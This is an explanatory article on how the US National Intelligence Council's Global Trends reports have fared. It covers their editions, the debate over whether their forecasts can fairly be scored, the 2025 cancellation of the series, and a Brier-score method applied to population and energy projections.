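# How the US National Intelligence Council's Global Trends Reports Have Held Up, and What Their Record Implies for Foresight on AI Hazards

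## What the Global Trends reports are and whether it is fair to score them

Global Trends is a series of public reports in which the US National Intelligence Council (NIC) described the world it expected, or thought possible, 13 to 20 years ahead. The NIC writes the US government's long-range and cross-agency intelligence assessments. It belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's 18 spy services, and most of its staff have been career officers on loan from the CIA and other agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026). Seven editions came out between 1997 and 2021. The director of national intelligence cancelled the eighth in 2025, when it was in draft.

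Four of the seven target years (2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025) have passed, so readers can now compare the reports for those years with what happened. The comparison is useful because governments want warning of AI hazards, the ways in which AI systems could cause serious harm through misuse, malfunction, loss of human control or social disruption. To get that warning, they would commission much the same kind of foresight, which is organised study of possible futures, meant to improve present decisions whether or not it makes predictions. But the NIC has insisted since at least 2008 that Global Trends does not try to predict the future, and if that is right, scoring the reports may be unfair.

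### The seven editions

| Edition | Published | Target year | Whom the authors consulted | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trends 2010 | 1997 | 2010 | Academics, journalists, business people and officials, at conferences in autumn 1996 | A most likely future |
| Global Trends 2015: A Dialogue About the Future With Nongovernment Experts | 2000 | 2015 | Specialists inside and outside the US government | Both: a main outlook and four alternative futures |
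| Mapping the Global Future (Global Trends 2020) | 2004 | 2020 | Outside experts, many of them at regional conferences abroad | Both: a main outlook and four fictional scenarios |
| Global Trends 2025: A Transformed World | 2008 | 2025 | Outside experts, with conferences on the security environment and on disruptive civil technologies | Both: a main outlook and four fictional scenarios |
| Global Trends 2030: Alternative Worlds | 2012 | 2030 | Experts in the US and abroad | Both: "megatrends" and four alternative worlds |
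| Global Trends: Paradox of Progress (Global Trends 2035) | 2017 | About 2035; no year in the title | Hundreds of experts in and out of government, in the US and abroad | Both: trends and three scenarios |
| Global Trends 2040: A More Contested World | 2021 | 2040 | Academics, Washington high school students, African civil society groups, Asian business leaders, foresight practitioners, South American environmental groups | Both: projections and five scenarios |

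A small group drafted the reports throughout. Barry Lowenkron, who directed the NIC's analytic group, was the principal drafter of Global Trends 2010. Mathew Burrows (1953–2026) was the leading author of the 2004, 2008 and 2012 editions, and in 2005 he set up the unit that later became the Strategic Futures Group, the series' home inside the NIC. Over the same years the drafters consulted a much wider range of outsiders, which gave them more ideas to choose from but doesn't show that they chose well.

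Any scoring depends on the distinction between forecasts, projections and scenarios, which the last column of the table does not show. A forecast is a statement that something will happen, or will happen with some probability, by a given time. For example, Global Trends 2010 said that Saddam Hussein would be gone from power in Iraq by 2010. A projection is a number for a future year, produced by extending a trend or running a model. The same edition projected that world population would grow by 1.2 billion to more than 7 billion by 2010, and that real income per head would grow by over 2 percent a year. A scenario is a story of one possible future, which its author does not claim is the likely one.

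Each needs a different test. The forecast about Saddam Hussein was either right or wrong, while the population projection can be scored by how far it was from the actual figure. A single scenario can't be scored as wrong, because it was not a prediction of what would happen.

### From one likely future to several possible ones

The 1997 edition consists largely of forecasts by design. Its scope note says the aim was to present "the most likely consequences of global trends" for key regions and states in 2010. Alternative scenarios were discussed at the conferences, but the edition deliberately omits a long list of them. It was also not intended to "forecast" surprises. The scope note gives the reason that discontinuities, meaning sharp breaks from an existing trend such as a financial crash or a pandemic, are rare, so the edition concentrates on gradual change and on how small changes add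 up.

This disclaimer excuses less than it seems to, because near the end of the same edition the NIC stated that no country, ideology or movement would emerge on a global scale by 2010 to threaten US interests. That forecast rules out a whole class of surprises, and if wrong, it is harder to excuse than failing to name the year of a crash. The premise that discontinuities are rare is also a claim about the world, and 13 years is long enough to reexamine it.

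By the second edition, *Global Trends 2015* (2000), the stated aim had shifted towards changing how readers think. The NIC's chairman wrote in it that the council had launched the work to get US policymakers to think "beyond their inboxes". The first edition had gone region by region, saying what would happen. *Global Trends 2015* instead set out to identify the "drivers" of change, decide which mattered most and mark the key uncertainties.

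The council openly broke with prediction in 2008, when its chairman wrote in his introduction to Global Trends 2025 that the report was "not meant to be an exercise in prediction or crystal ball-gazing". He promised "a range of possibilities and potential discontinuities" instead. The 1997 report had set such discontinuities aside as too rare to consider.

Gregory Treverton, who chaired the National Intelligence Council (NIC) when *Global Trends: Paradox of Progress* appeared in 2017, took the target year off the cover. He wrote in his introductory letter that a date in the title "conveys a false precision". *Global Trends 2040* restored the year but kept the caveat, stating that its goal was "not to offer a specific prediction of the world in 2040".

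The NIC explains this drift by saying that many futures are possible and an honest analyst presents several. A sceptic would point out that a report without predictions can never be wrong. Both readings fit the documents. To choose between them, we need to check whether the later editions stopped making forecasts or only stopped calling them forecasts.

### Who reads them, and why they are public

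The National Intelligence Council writes the Global Trends reports first for a new president's team. Treverton explained in his 2017 letter that the council had added a five-year outlook to the usual one covering decades, to make the edition more useful to an incoming administration. The council also finishes its research before the winner of the presidential election is known and releases the report afterwards, as a common starting point for whoever takes office, according to World Politics Review's *How to Read the National Intelligence Council's Latest Global Trends Report*. In 2004 and 2012, the sitting president won re-election, so there was no new administration. The reports make no explicit policy recommendations.

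Treverton also wrote that Global Trends represents how the NIC is thinking, not the official, coordinated view of the US intelligence community or US policy. A bad miss in Global Trends 2025 should therefore count against the NIC and its consultants, but it is weak evidence about the classified estimates that the agencies negotiate line by line.

The NIC published Global Trends 2010 partly because interest in it persisted after a limited circulation in February 1997, and it reissued the text for the general public that November. The conferences behind the study were unclassified, though speakers had been promised that nobody would quote them by name. The NIC's *What is Global Trends?* later gave a fuller reason for publishing, which is that consulting people around the world and then sharing the results with them helps the US government learn from perspectives other than its own. Secrecy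 would make that awkward, because an analyst can hardly test a classified draft on a business leader in Asia. Publication also leaves a dated text that nobody can quietly revise, though the NIC may not have intended this.

### The quarrel over scoring

In September 2012, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, both at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote about the series in *Trending Upward*, an article for *Foreign Policy*. Tetlock had spent years measuring how well experts forecast. They wrote that most experts do only slightly better than chance when looking five years ahead, and the NIC was trying to look 15 to 20 years ahead. In a passage reprinted in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting*, they doubted that anybody could beat chance by much at that range. They still asked whether the NIC could attach "more explicit, testable, and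 accurate probabilities" to the futures it described.

One of their examples of a scorable claim is the 1997 statement that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010, which is precise enough that two readers would later agree on whether it came true. They called the 2008 statement that the world would be multipolar by 2025 generic. Two well-informed readers could disagree in good faith about whether that had happened.

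They argued that the NIC should run experiments on improving the reports even if one were 80 or 90 percent sure that the reports could not get any better, because the government routinely makes decisions worth billions. For example, if the experiments cost $5 million and had a one in ten chance of helping, success would need to be worth $50 million for them to break even, which is 1 percent of a single $5 billion decision. The experiments would produce that benefit only if somebody making the decision used the better probabilities.

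Horowitz and Tetlock granted that even an edition that hardly improves anyone's knowledge of the future is useful, because writing it connects intelligence analysts with academics and business people who see the world differently, and makes policymakers step back from daily business. They did not accuse the NIC's analysts of a lack of effort. That December, Horowitz told The Washington Times (2012) that the analysts' task is "extremely hard". He blamed the failure to foresee the attacks of September 2001 on a lack of imagination, since people in and out of government knew that the threat from non-state groups was growing but did not picture where it could lead.

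Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, published a reply within days, *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012). The blogger liked the article but doubted its premises. The post questioned whether slightly better probabilities would make the United States any safer when the world is growing more complex and decision-makers already have their own picture of the future. It also raised the possibility that better probabilities might do harm by giving officials an unfounded sense that somebody knows what is coming. The blogger wanted to keep exercises like Global Trends, suspecting that they reveal more about the present than about the future, but saw little reason to spend more on them.

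The Duck of Minerva reply also raises a point about whether scoring is fair. A government that believes a forecast may act on it and make it false, in which case a successful warning would count as a miss.

This is right in principle, and it matters for claims about things US policy can change, such as a weapons programme or an alliance. It matters much less for claims about the size of the world's population or the share of energy that comes from fossil fuels. It is also hard to reconcile with the blogger's other doubt, about whether policymakers get much from Global Trends. If they get little, the reports can seldom have changed the future they described. Anyone who excuses a particular miss on these grounds should be able to name the decision that averted the event and show that the report contributed to it.

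### What remains open to scoring

Take the NIC entirely at its word, and a good deal is still fair game.

Global Trends 2010 is the easiest edition to score because it said it was giving the most likely outcome. It makes many definite predictions, such as "The next 15 years will witness the transformation of North Korea". It also predicted that a Palestinian state would exist in fact, if not in law, by 2010, that Mexico's long-ruling party would lose its dominance, and that China would not become East Asia's dominant military power in the period. Other statements in the same edition can't be scored because no event could prove them wrong. For example, it said that Boris Yeltsin's successors in Moscow "could" try to stop Russia's drift, and that an Asian counterpart to the OECD, the rich countries' economic club, "may" emerge.

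A fair scorer has to allow for the fact that "most likely" does not mean certain. If the NIC thought each of ten forecasts was 70 percent likely, it should have expected three to fail, and treating those three as blunders would penalize it for getting the odds right. Because the NIC printed no numbers, nobody can tell how many failures it expected. This is a better argument for Horowitz and Tetlock's proposal than the one about billion-dollar decisions, because explicit probabilities would have protected the NIC from unfair criticism as well as exposing its errors. The proposal was also not unusual for intelligence work. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) notes that Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for all the agencies, includes a common vocabulary for how probable an event is.

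The claims in the later editions need sorting before anyone scores them, and the NIC did much of this itself in Global Trends 2040. It wrote in the introduction that it could offer projections "with a reasonable degree of confidence" on demographics, environment, economics and technology, so those can fairly be scored. The report claims less certainty in its middle part, on how societies, states and the international system will respond, because that depends on people's choices. The five scenarios at the end are meant only to widen the reader's sense of what could happen, so no single one can fairly be marked wrong. But a reader in 2040 can fairly judge whether the world ended up within the range the five scenarios cover.

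The text that follows the 2008 disclaimer weakens it. After saying that Global Trends 2025 was not an exercise in prediction, the chairman listed preliminary assessments, the first of which says that the whole post-1945 international system "will" undergo a revolution. That is a forecast, whatever the preface calls it, though it defines the event so loosely that it may not be worth much.

The NIC has in practice accepted the principle of checking its past reports. Global Trends 2015 describes having "tested the judgments" of the 1997 edition over the intervening years, and work on Global Trends 2040 began with a review of earlier editions for lessons. Outside scholars have started too. In *Assessing Futures Intelligence*, Wirtz and colleagues look back at Global Trends 2025 and find several analytical biases in it. A scorecard cannot test the claim that the reports widen thinking. That would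 require finding out what officials read and what they did differently afterwards, and neither side of the 2012 exchange brought such evidence.

### How the series stopped

On 20 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told her staff that she was abolishing the Strategic Futures Group. This was part of a much larger cut to ODNI, which had nearly 2,000 employees when she took over that February and was heading for about 1,300, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff*. In her letter she called the group and an advisory body called the External Research Council a hub "for injecting partisan priorities" into intelligence work.

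ODNI gave its reasons in a fact sheet. It said the Strategic Futures Group had neglected its purpose, which ODNI described as "strategic and long-range forecasting", although the NIC had avoided the word "forecasting" for 17 years. It also said that members of a "deep state" had used the group to push a partisan agenda. Finally, it said that Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft of the 2025 edition and found that the draft violated professional standards of analysis to advance a political agenda contrary to all of the president's national security priorities.

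That last sentence makes two largely unrelated charges. Breaking analytic standards is a fault in any intelligence product. ODNI could show this by citing the standard and the passage that breaks it, but its fact sheet cites neither. Conflicting with a president's priorities is not an analytic fault in a report whose research is finished before anyone knows who the president will be.

Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reports that former officials gave the New York Times another explanation, that the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, denied that the series had ever pursued a political agenda and called the attack on its writers' professionalism "basically offensive and wrong".

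Paul Pillar, a former US intelligence officer, made the most detailed rebuttal, in The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*. He argued that Global Trends is further removed from current policy fights than almost anything else the intelligence agencies produce, apart from work on narrow technical questions such as the range of a foreign gun, because it looks far ahead and describes problems without proposing solutions. His case rests on earlier editions and how the NIC made them, so it applies to the 2025 draft only by analogy, and that draft could differ from its predecessors. Outsiders cannot check the accusation because ODNI, which made it, has withheld the draft.

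Nothing in the public record up to early December 2026 suggests that the draft has come out or that a successor is being prepared. In May 2026, ODNI's web page on the National Intelligence Council still described the purpose of Global Trends as though the series were continuing.

The council has meanwhile shrunk. Gabbard dismissed its chair and vice chair in 2025, after it produced an assessment of a Venezuelan gang that undercut the administration's case for deportations. After she resigned in May 2026, her temporary replacement, the housing regulator Bill Pulte, removed at least 21 of the NIC's career staff, by Curlee and Feinberg's count. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) described a "whole-scale hollowing out" of the council and reported that the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe were among those gone.

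Jay Clayton, whom the Senate confirmed as director on 28 July 2026, has begun to reverse some of this. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that he wants to return ODNI to its traditional functions. *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting NBC News, reports that he is asking some of the dismissed staff to come back. Neither account mentions Global Trends. Restarting it would take time as well as staff, because each edition requires many months of work and has to be largely complete by the time a new president arrives. An edition for the administration that takes office in January 2029 would need a team well before the 2028 election.

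For now, the government's main public outlook on threats has a much shorter horizon. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) covers AI under technological challenges, but it concentrates on threats "primarily during the next year". Think tanks have taken over the longer-range work, including the Atlantic Council, whose *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) looks a decade ahead. In October 2026 Clayton, who runs the office that used to publish the government's 20-year view, also became the president's lead official on AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

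## Turning the reports' sentences into claims that can be scored

Scoring a Global Trends report takes a series of choices. The scorer should make most of them before looking at what happened, because somebody who knows the outcome can bend each choice towards the verdict they expect. The steps run in this order:

1. Pick sentences by a stated rule.
2. Sort them into projections, directional claims, events, conditionals and scenarios.
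3. Give each one a date and a resolution rule, which settles beforehand how to decide whether it came true.
4. Turn words such as "likely" into a range of probabilities.
5. Choose a baseline, meaning a simple rival forecast that the report has to beat to earn credit.
6. Score the claims.
7. List the major events that the report left out.

### Picking and sorting the sentences

A good selection rule produces the same list when a stranger applies it to the same text. For Global Trends 2015, the rule might be to take every sentence in the overview that contains both "will" and a number. Many classified reports open with a summary of their key judgments, and Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, suggest that analysts log those judgments in a database as they write them. They were responding to the many officials over the years who thought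 that nobody could measure the accuracy of intelligence.

One of those officials, the senior CIA analyst Abbot Smith, wrote in 1969 that scoring nearly 20 years of national estimates would mean going through at least 25,000 judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that four people could keep up by each checking one judgment a day. It would take five, since 25,000 judgments over 20 years is 1,250 a year, and one person working 250 days a year would check 250. That is still a small staff, and scoring one public report every four years is a much smaller job.

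The next step is to sort the sentences. These examples all come from Global Trends 2015.

| Kind of claim | Example | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | World population will be 7.2 billion in 2015 | Percentage error |
| Directional claim | Greenhouse gas emissions will increase substantially | Right or wrong, once the scorer has put a number on "substantially" |
| Event | The Kyoto Protocol on climate change is unlikely to come into force soon or without substantial modification | Brier score (explained below) |
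| Conditional | The populations of Italy and Spain will decline unless birth rates or immigration increase dramatically | Only if the condition held |
| Scenario | Any of the four alternative futures in the appendix | No score for a single one |

The NIC's conditional claim about Spain can't be scored as a hit or a miss because its condition wasn't met. Spain's population grew by several million between 2000 and 2015, but most of that growth came from a wave of immigration. A scorer who overlooked the condition could easily mistake the growth for a miss.

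The Kyoto claim needs a date. The treaty came into force in February 2005, a little over four years after the NIC published the report. Scorers could disagree about whether that counts as "soon", and one who decides in 2026 will be tempted to decide by whether they like the report. Friedman and Zeckhauser make the same point with an invented forecast that Syria's ruler, Bashar al-Assad, will probably fall. If the deadline is "soon", people can argue about whether the forecast came true, but "by 31 December 2015" settles it. Assad fell in December 2024, so the dated version would have failed, while a defender of the undated one could have kept saying "not yet" for years.

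### From words to a Brier score

Most Global Trends forecasts come without numbers, so the scorer has to supply them. Friedman and Zeckhauser start from a scale of seven expressions that US intelligence agencies printed in their 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. If the seven evenly divide the range from 0 to 100 percent, each covers about 14 points. "Likely" then means 58 to 72 percent, with a midpoint of 65. This is close to the 69 percent or so that people take the word to mean, according to an analysis averaging 20 studies. Even spacing works less well at the low end of the scale, where "very unlikely" comes out at about 21 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser concede that the method is far from ideal. Asking several readers what number each sentence implies and averaging their answers is more careful, but takes much more work.

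Global Trends 2010 and Global Trends 2015 predate that scale, and many of their forecasts just use "will". Reading "will" as 100 percent would be harsh, so a scorer might treat it as 90 percent, then rescore the forecasts at 80 and 99 percent. If the verdict on a report changes, it depends more on how the scorer reads "will" than on the NIC's foresight.

With a probability in hand, the scorer can calculate a Brier score. This is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a set of forecasts, it is the average:

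Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.7 and it happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

Now suppose they make ten such forecasts and seven of the events happen. The average is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. On the same ten events, somebody who said 0.5 every time would score 0.25, and somebody who said 0.95 every time would do worse still, at 0.27. A simple count of hits would rate the 0.7 and 0.95 forecasters equally, because both leaned the right way seven times out of ten. The Brier score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If you think the chance is 0.7 but say 1.0 to sound decisive, you should expect a score of 0.30 instead of 0.21.

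A forecaster who says 0.7 ten times and sees seven of the events happen is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Calibration takes many forecasts to measure, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 0.7 ten times will see five or fewer of the events happen about 15 percent of the time by chance. Well-calibrated forecasts can also be useless. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of a meteorologist who works where it rains one day in ten and announces a 10 percent chance of rain every morning. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but never help anybody decide whether to take an umbrella.

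Calculating a Brier score requires a probability, and "could" doesn't give one. In Global Trends 2015, the National Intelligence Council wrote that conflicts over immigration or social services in major European states "could dampen economic growth". Someone could honestly write that whether they put the chance at 1 percent or 90 percent. If the event did not happen, the first forecast would score 0.0001 and the second 0.81, so any score for the sentence would come from a number the scorer made up. Even with a stated probability, the sentence would be hard to score because nobody can observe how fast Europe would have grown without the conflicts.

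### Baselines

A Brier score means little without a comparison, because some questions are much easier than others. The best possible forecast for a coin toss is 0.5, which scores 0.25. The best possible forecast that the top card of a shuffled pack is an ace is 1 in 13, which scores about 0.071 on average over many shuffles. (Friedman and Zeckhauser print 0.077, which is the probability itself.) Neither forecast could be improved, yet the second looks more than three times better. Friedman and Zeckhauser would therefore compare scores only among people working on similar questions.

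There is no second set of Global Trends forecasts to compare against, so a scorer has to construct a baseline. The simplest baseline is that nothing changes. A slightly better one is that the current rate of change continues. For an event, the baseline is how often such events happened in the past. For population and energy, the projections that other public agencies published at about the same time are a tougher baseline. The NIC gets no credit for a figure that a reader could have copied from a UN table.

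### What a hit rate leaves out

In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which wrote the government's main intelligence assessments, checked 36 of its judgments about Communist intentions since January 1947. It found that 25 had proved correct and three, all about China, were wrong. It classed the other eight as "not yet proved incorrect". *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025), a review by a former US counterintelligence analyst, reports these results.

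That is a hit rate of 69 percent, or 89 percent if the eight open cases are excluded. But the committee had completely missed the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and North Korea's attack on the South in 1950. Neither miss lowers the hit rate, because the committee had made no judgment about either event that could be marked wrong. The committee pointed this out itself.

This is why the procedure ends with a list of omissions. The list needs a selection rule, since anyone can think of something a report failed to mention. One option is to take the deadliest and costliest events of the period from a published database and check whether the report called each one unlikely or never raised it. Friedman and Zeckhauser treat these as different failures, and the second is worse for a government that wants warning. A sentence with "could" earns some credit here because it shows that the authors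 had at least thought of the possibility.

Easy claims also inflate a hit rate. Smith complained that many judgments in national estimates were "simply too easy", and compared the resulting average to that of a major-league baseball team playing amateurs. Analysts score easily when they extend the present in a straight line, according to *The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019), an article by an intelligence analyst in the CIA's own journal. When they have to forecast a break with the past or look several years ahead, he writes, even the most seasoned are throwing darts. He cites a panel, set up by the CIA's director in 1983 to study large surprises, that blamed the most serious errors on forecasts of a single outcome and on a "prejudice toward continuity".

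Most trends continue, so a report that mostly extends them will have a high hit rate and still miss the changes its readers most need to know about. Hand-picking the claims to score makes the hit rate even more misleading. An admirer of Global Trends 2015 could defend it by quoting its statement that fossil fuels would remain dominant, and a critic could fault it by quoting its figure for natural gas from the same page.

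### The procedure applied to population and energy

Population and energy claims are good ones to practise on because they contain numbers that can be checked against official statistics. The table below shows what Global Trends 2010 and Global Trends 2015 projected for world population, Russia's population, oil and gas demand, and energy prices. The selection and error calculations are this reference's own. The table isn't a verdict on either report because it omits some of their other figures, such as those for total energy demand and the growth of very large cities.

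The world population figures are from FRED's *Population, Total for World*, a World Bank series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes. The oil and gas figures draw on the outlooks of the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency. EIA's *International Energy Outlook 2016* (2016) puts oil demand at 90 million barrels a day in 2012 and projects 100 million in 2020. A straight line between them gives about 94 million for 2015. The gas figure is a projection from EIA's *International Energy Outlook 2004* (2004), so that row is provisional.

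| Edition | Projection | Later figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trends 2010 | World population over 7 billion in 2010 | 7.001 billion | None (0.0% measured from 7 billion) |
| Global Trends 2015 | World population of 7.2 billion in 2015 | 7.441 billion | −3.2% |
| Global Trends 2015 | Russia's population "as low as" 130 to 135 million in 2015 | About 144 million | −6% to −10% if read as a forecast, but it was a low case |
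| Global Trends 2015 | Oil demand up from 75 million to more than 100 million barrels a day in 2015 | About 94 million | About +6% or more |
| Global Trends 2015 | Gas use up by more than 100% in 15 years | Up 31% from 2001 to 2015, as projected in 2004 | About +50% (provisional) |
| Global Trends 2015 | No substantial rise in real energy prices | Oil about three times its 2000 price in 2012, and about a third above it in 2015, after inflation | No number to compare |

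The first row is a hit by fewer than a million people, and only because statisticians have revised their estimates upwards. It was a narrow miss when *World Population to reach 10 billion by 2100* (2012), the United Nations press release for the 2010 edition of its estimates, described the current total as "close to 7 billion". The figure for 2015 has also been revised. The United Nations' *World Population 2015 Wallchart* (2015) gave it as 7.349 billion, which would make the NIC's error 2.0 percent instead of 3.2. A resolution rule therefore has to name both the data series and the year of the edition.

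The error is only 2 or 3 percent partly because the total includes the 6.1 billion people already alive in 2000. The NIC had to project only the growth, which it put at about 1.1 billion people. The UN's 2015 figure implies growth of about 1.25 billion, so the NIC's projection of growth was roughly a tenth too low.

A simple baseline that assumes constant growth does better. The NIC reported that world population was growing by 1.3 percent a year and expected the rate to fall to about 1 percent by 2015. Holding the rate at 1.3 percent for 15 years gives 7.4 billion, which is within 1 percent of either official figure. Growth slowed, as the NIC expected, but by less. The UN put the average rate for 2010 to 2015 at 1.2 percent.

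The UN's own demographers made a similar mistake in 1996, when they projected 8.04 billion people for 2025, 2 percent below the current figure. Their projections over longer periods show how predictable world population is. *World Population Totals for 1980*, the UN's table of its past projections, lists eight for the year 2000 that were made between 1957 and 1984. They range from 6.12 to 6.49 billion, compared with the 6.1 billion that the NIC gave for that year. The 1984 projection for 2025 was 8.21 billion, and the FRED figure is now 8.215 billion. The NIC wrote in Global Trends 2015 that its demographic judgments rested mainly on "informed extrapolation of existing trends".

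The NIC wrote that Russia's population "may drop" from 146 million to "as low as" 130 to 135 million. It gave no central figure and no probability, so the actual population of 144 million doesn't contradict it, but somebody who remembers only the numbers will think that the NIC badly overestimated the decline. The NIC also said without hedging that Russia's population would decline. That claim can be scored, and the population did fall, by about 2 million. But the score depends on whether the resolution rule counts Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014, because adding its roughly 2 million people offsets almost all of the decline.

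The NIC overestimated growth in oil demand, as did the specialists at EIA. *International Energy Outlook 2000* (2000) projected that world demand would grow by 1.9 percent a year, from 73 million barrels a day in 1997 to 113 million in 2020. That implies 102 or 103 million in 2015, which matches the NIC's "more than 100 million." As with population, the error looks worse when measured on the change, since the NIC expected demand to rise by at least 25 million barrels a day and it rose by about 19 million.

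The earlier edition had been further off. Global Trends 2010, published in 1997, said in the text now on ODNI's website that by 2010 the world would need added oil production "on the order of what OPEC produces now". OPEC is the cartel of major oil exporters. Three years later, the NIC expected a rise of at least 25 million barrels a day by 2015, which it described as almost as large as OPEC's output. The 1997 claim therefore implies at least 25 million extra barrels a day by 2010. According to EIA figures, demand had grown by only 17 million by 2012.

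On gas, by contrast, the NIC departed from the specialists' forecast and did worse. It wrote that gas use would grow by more than 100 percent in 15 years. In its March 2000 outlook, the EIA expected growth of 104 percent, but over the 23 years from 1997 to 2020, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA sees strong world oil demand*. Growth at that pace comes to about 59 percent in 15 years. Somebody at the NIC may have applied the 23-year figure to a 15-year period, though Global Trends 2015 does not give a source. By 2004 the EIA expected a rise of only 31 percent between 2001 and 2015. Actual growth was somewhat faster than that, but gas use came nowhere near doubling.

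How the claim about prices scores depends almost entirely on how one reads it. The NIC wrote that meeting the growth in demand would not "lead to substantial price increases in real terms". The EIA took much the same view. Its 2000 outlook projected an oil price of $22 a barrel in 2020, in 1998 dollars, and its *International Energy Outlook 2001* (2001) projected a drop from about $27.60 in 2000 to $20.50 by 2003. Oil averaged more than $100 a barrel from 2011 to 2013 and then fell to about $50 in 2015. A scorer who looks at the whole period will call the NIC's claim a clear miss, but one who looks only at 2015 will find a real increase of about a third and have to decide whether that is "substantial".

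These comparisons suggest that the NIC added little to the numbers. A reader with the UN's and the EIA's tables would have been about as well informed on world population and oil, and better informed on gas. This isn't necessarily a criticism, since an intelligence council isn't expected to collect its own census data. The NIC also described the political effects of these trends, for example that population growth and urbanization would "foster instability" where political systems were brittle. Claims of that kind are the reason to have a Global Trends report, but they are much harder to score.

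The specialist agencies also attached disclaimers to their numbers. The International Energy Agency stated in the foreword to its *World Energy Outlook* (2000) that the study "does not try to predict the future", but it published projections to 2020 that anyone can now compare with the outcome.

### How scoring goes wrong

Hindsight is the hardest problem to remove. Everybody scoring Global Trends 2015 today knows about the 2008 financial crisis, and passages that once looked like routine caution now look like warnings. It helps to have one person write the resolution rules from the text alone and two others apply them separately, then compare results. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, grades the quality of its reports in a similar way. Riehle says two analysts from outside the division that wrote a report score it independently and then discuss any differences.

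Lenient reading is more common, and vague writing makes it easier. The British reviewers of 1951 admitted that the committee had sometimes drafted "somewhat equivocally" and so allowed itself "a fairly wide margin of error". In the 1970s, US officials kept score of their political estimates for a year. Half of the events never resolved. Many of the rest happened, but not quite as the analysts had described, and some of the judgments had been almost certain to prove right.

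Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest entering an outcome as 0.5 when it is a toss-up whether the event occurred. A forecast of 0.7 would then score (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04, which is better than the 0.09 it would get if the event had clearly happened. An analyst could therefore improve their average by writing forecasts that nobody can settle. It would be safer to average the two possible scores, 0.09 and 0.49, which gives 0.29, or to leave such claims out and report how many there were.

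It is easy to count the same thing twice by accident. Global Trends 2015 gives the figure of 7.2 billion people in both its overview and its main text, so scoring every sentence would count it twice. Less obviously, the misses on oil demand and oil prices are partly the same miss, because expensive oil holds down demand. Treating them as two independent failures overstates the evidence against the NIC.

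Finally, a forecast can come true for reasons its author did not have in mind. A scorer who looked only at 2015 might decide that oil prices had not risen substantially and count the NIC's forecast as correct. The NIC had expected new technology to keep oil plentiful, and pointed to drilling in deep water and other remote places. But prices fell in 2014 and 2015 largely because of a US shale oil boom, after several years of high prices that the NIC had not expected. The NIC deserves some credit for believing in technology, but much less than the result alone suggests. One remedy is to score the stated reasons as separate claims.

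In the opposite case, which came up in the quarrel over scoring, a warning prevents the event it describes. Riehle reports that when General Martin Herem took command of Estonia's defence forces in 2018, he told his intelligence chief that failure was "written into your job description". Critics would complain of a false alarm if Estonia mobilized and the enemy held back, and of a missed attack if war came without warning.

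### Accuracy among other yardsticks

US intelligence agencies tried to measure their accuracy long before Global Trends existed. From 1955 to about 1962, the Office of National Estimates, which wrote the government's most authoritative intelligence judgments, carried out nearly 150 "validity studies" of its own work. Riehle recounts that reviewers classed each judgment as on target, off the mark or impossible to tell. They concluded that most of the estimates they examined had held up, but they never produced an overall average. Sherman Kent, who ran the office, found that it could identify clear successes and failures on measurable things, such as economic growth or the date when a new weapon would be ready. It had much more trouble evaluating its estimates of less tangible matters, and Kent was relieved when the programme petered out.

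Smith, who worked on the studies, came to believe that a complete statistical audit was impossible. He worried about the number of judgments, and about those that were conditional or appeared in subordinate clauses. He also thought the overall impression a paper gives matters as much as any one sentence in it. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that some statements can never be checked, such as those about what a foreign leader is thinking, but they point out that baseball teams measure batting even though fielding is hard to measure. They argue that the useful question is how reliable the judgments are as a group.

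This argument depends heavily on how many judgments are clear enough to check, and the available figures vary. Both articles cite a study of Canadian intelligence forecasts. Riehle writes that 80 percent were clear enough to judge, while Friedman and Zeckhauser report that the researchers could use 1,943 out of 2,897, or 67 percent. The two figures may come from different stages of the same sorting. In a review that ODNI published in 2016, 87 percent of the agencies' judgments about the future proved accurate, compared with about 56 percent for the Office of Naval Intelligence. But Riehle adds that 45 percent of all judgments were unclear. If the 87 percent covers only the clear ones, fewer than half of the judgments were both clear and right.

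Smith was therefore too pessimistic about some of the claims and realistic about the rest. Anyone with public statistics can check the population and energy claims in an afternoon. Many of the political claims will remain unresolved, and an honest scorecard has to show how many. Friedman and Zeckhauser make the fair point that a statement too vague to check later was probably not much help to a decision-maker at the time.

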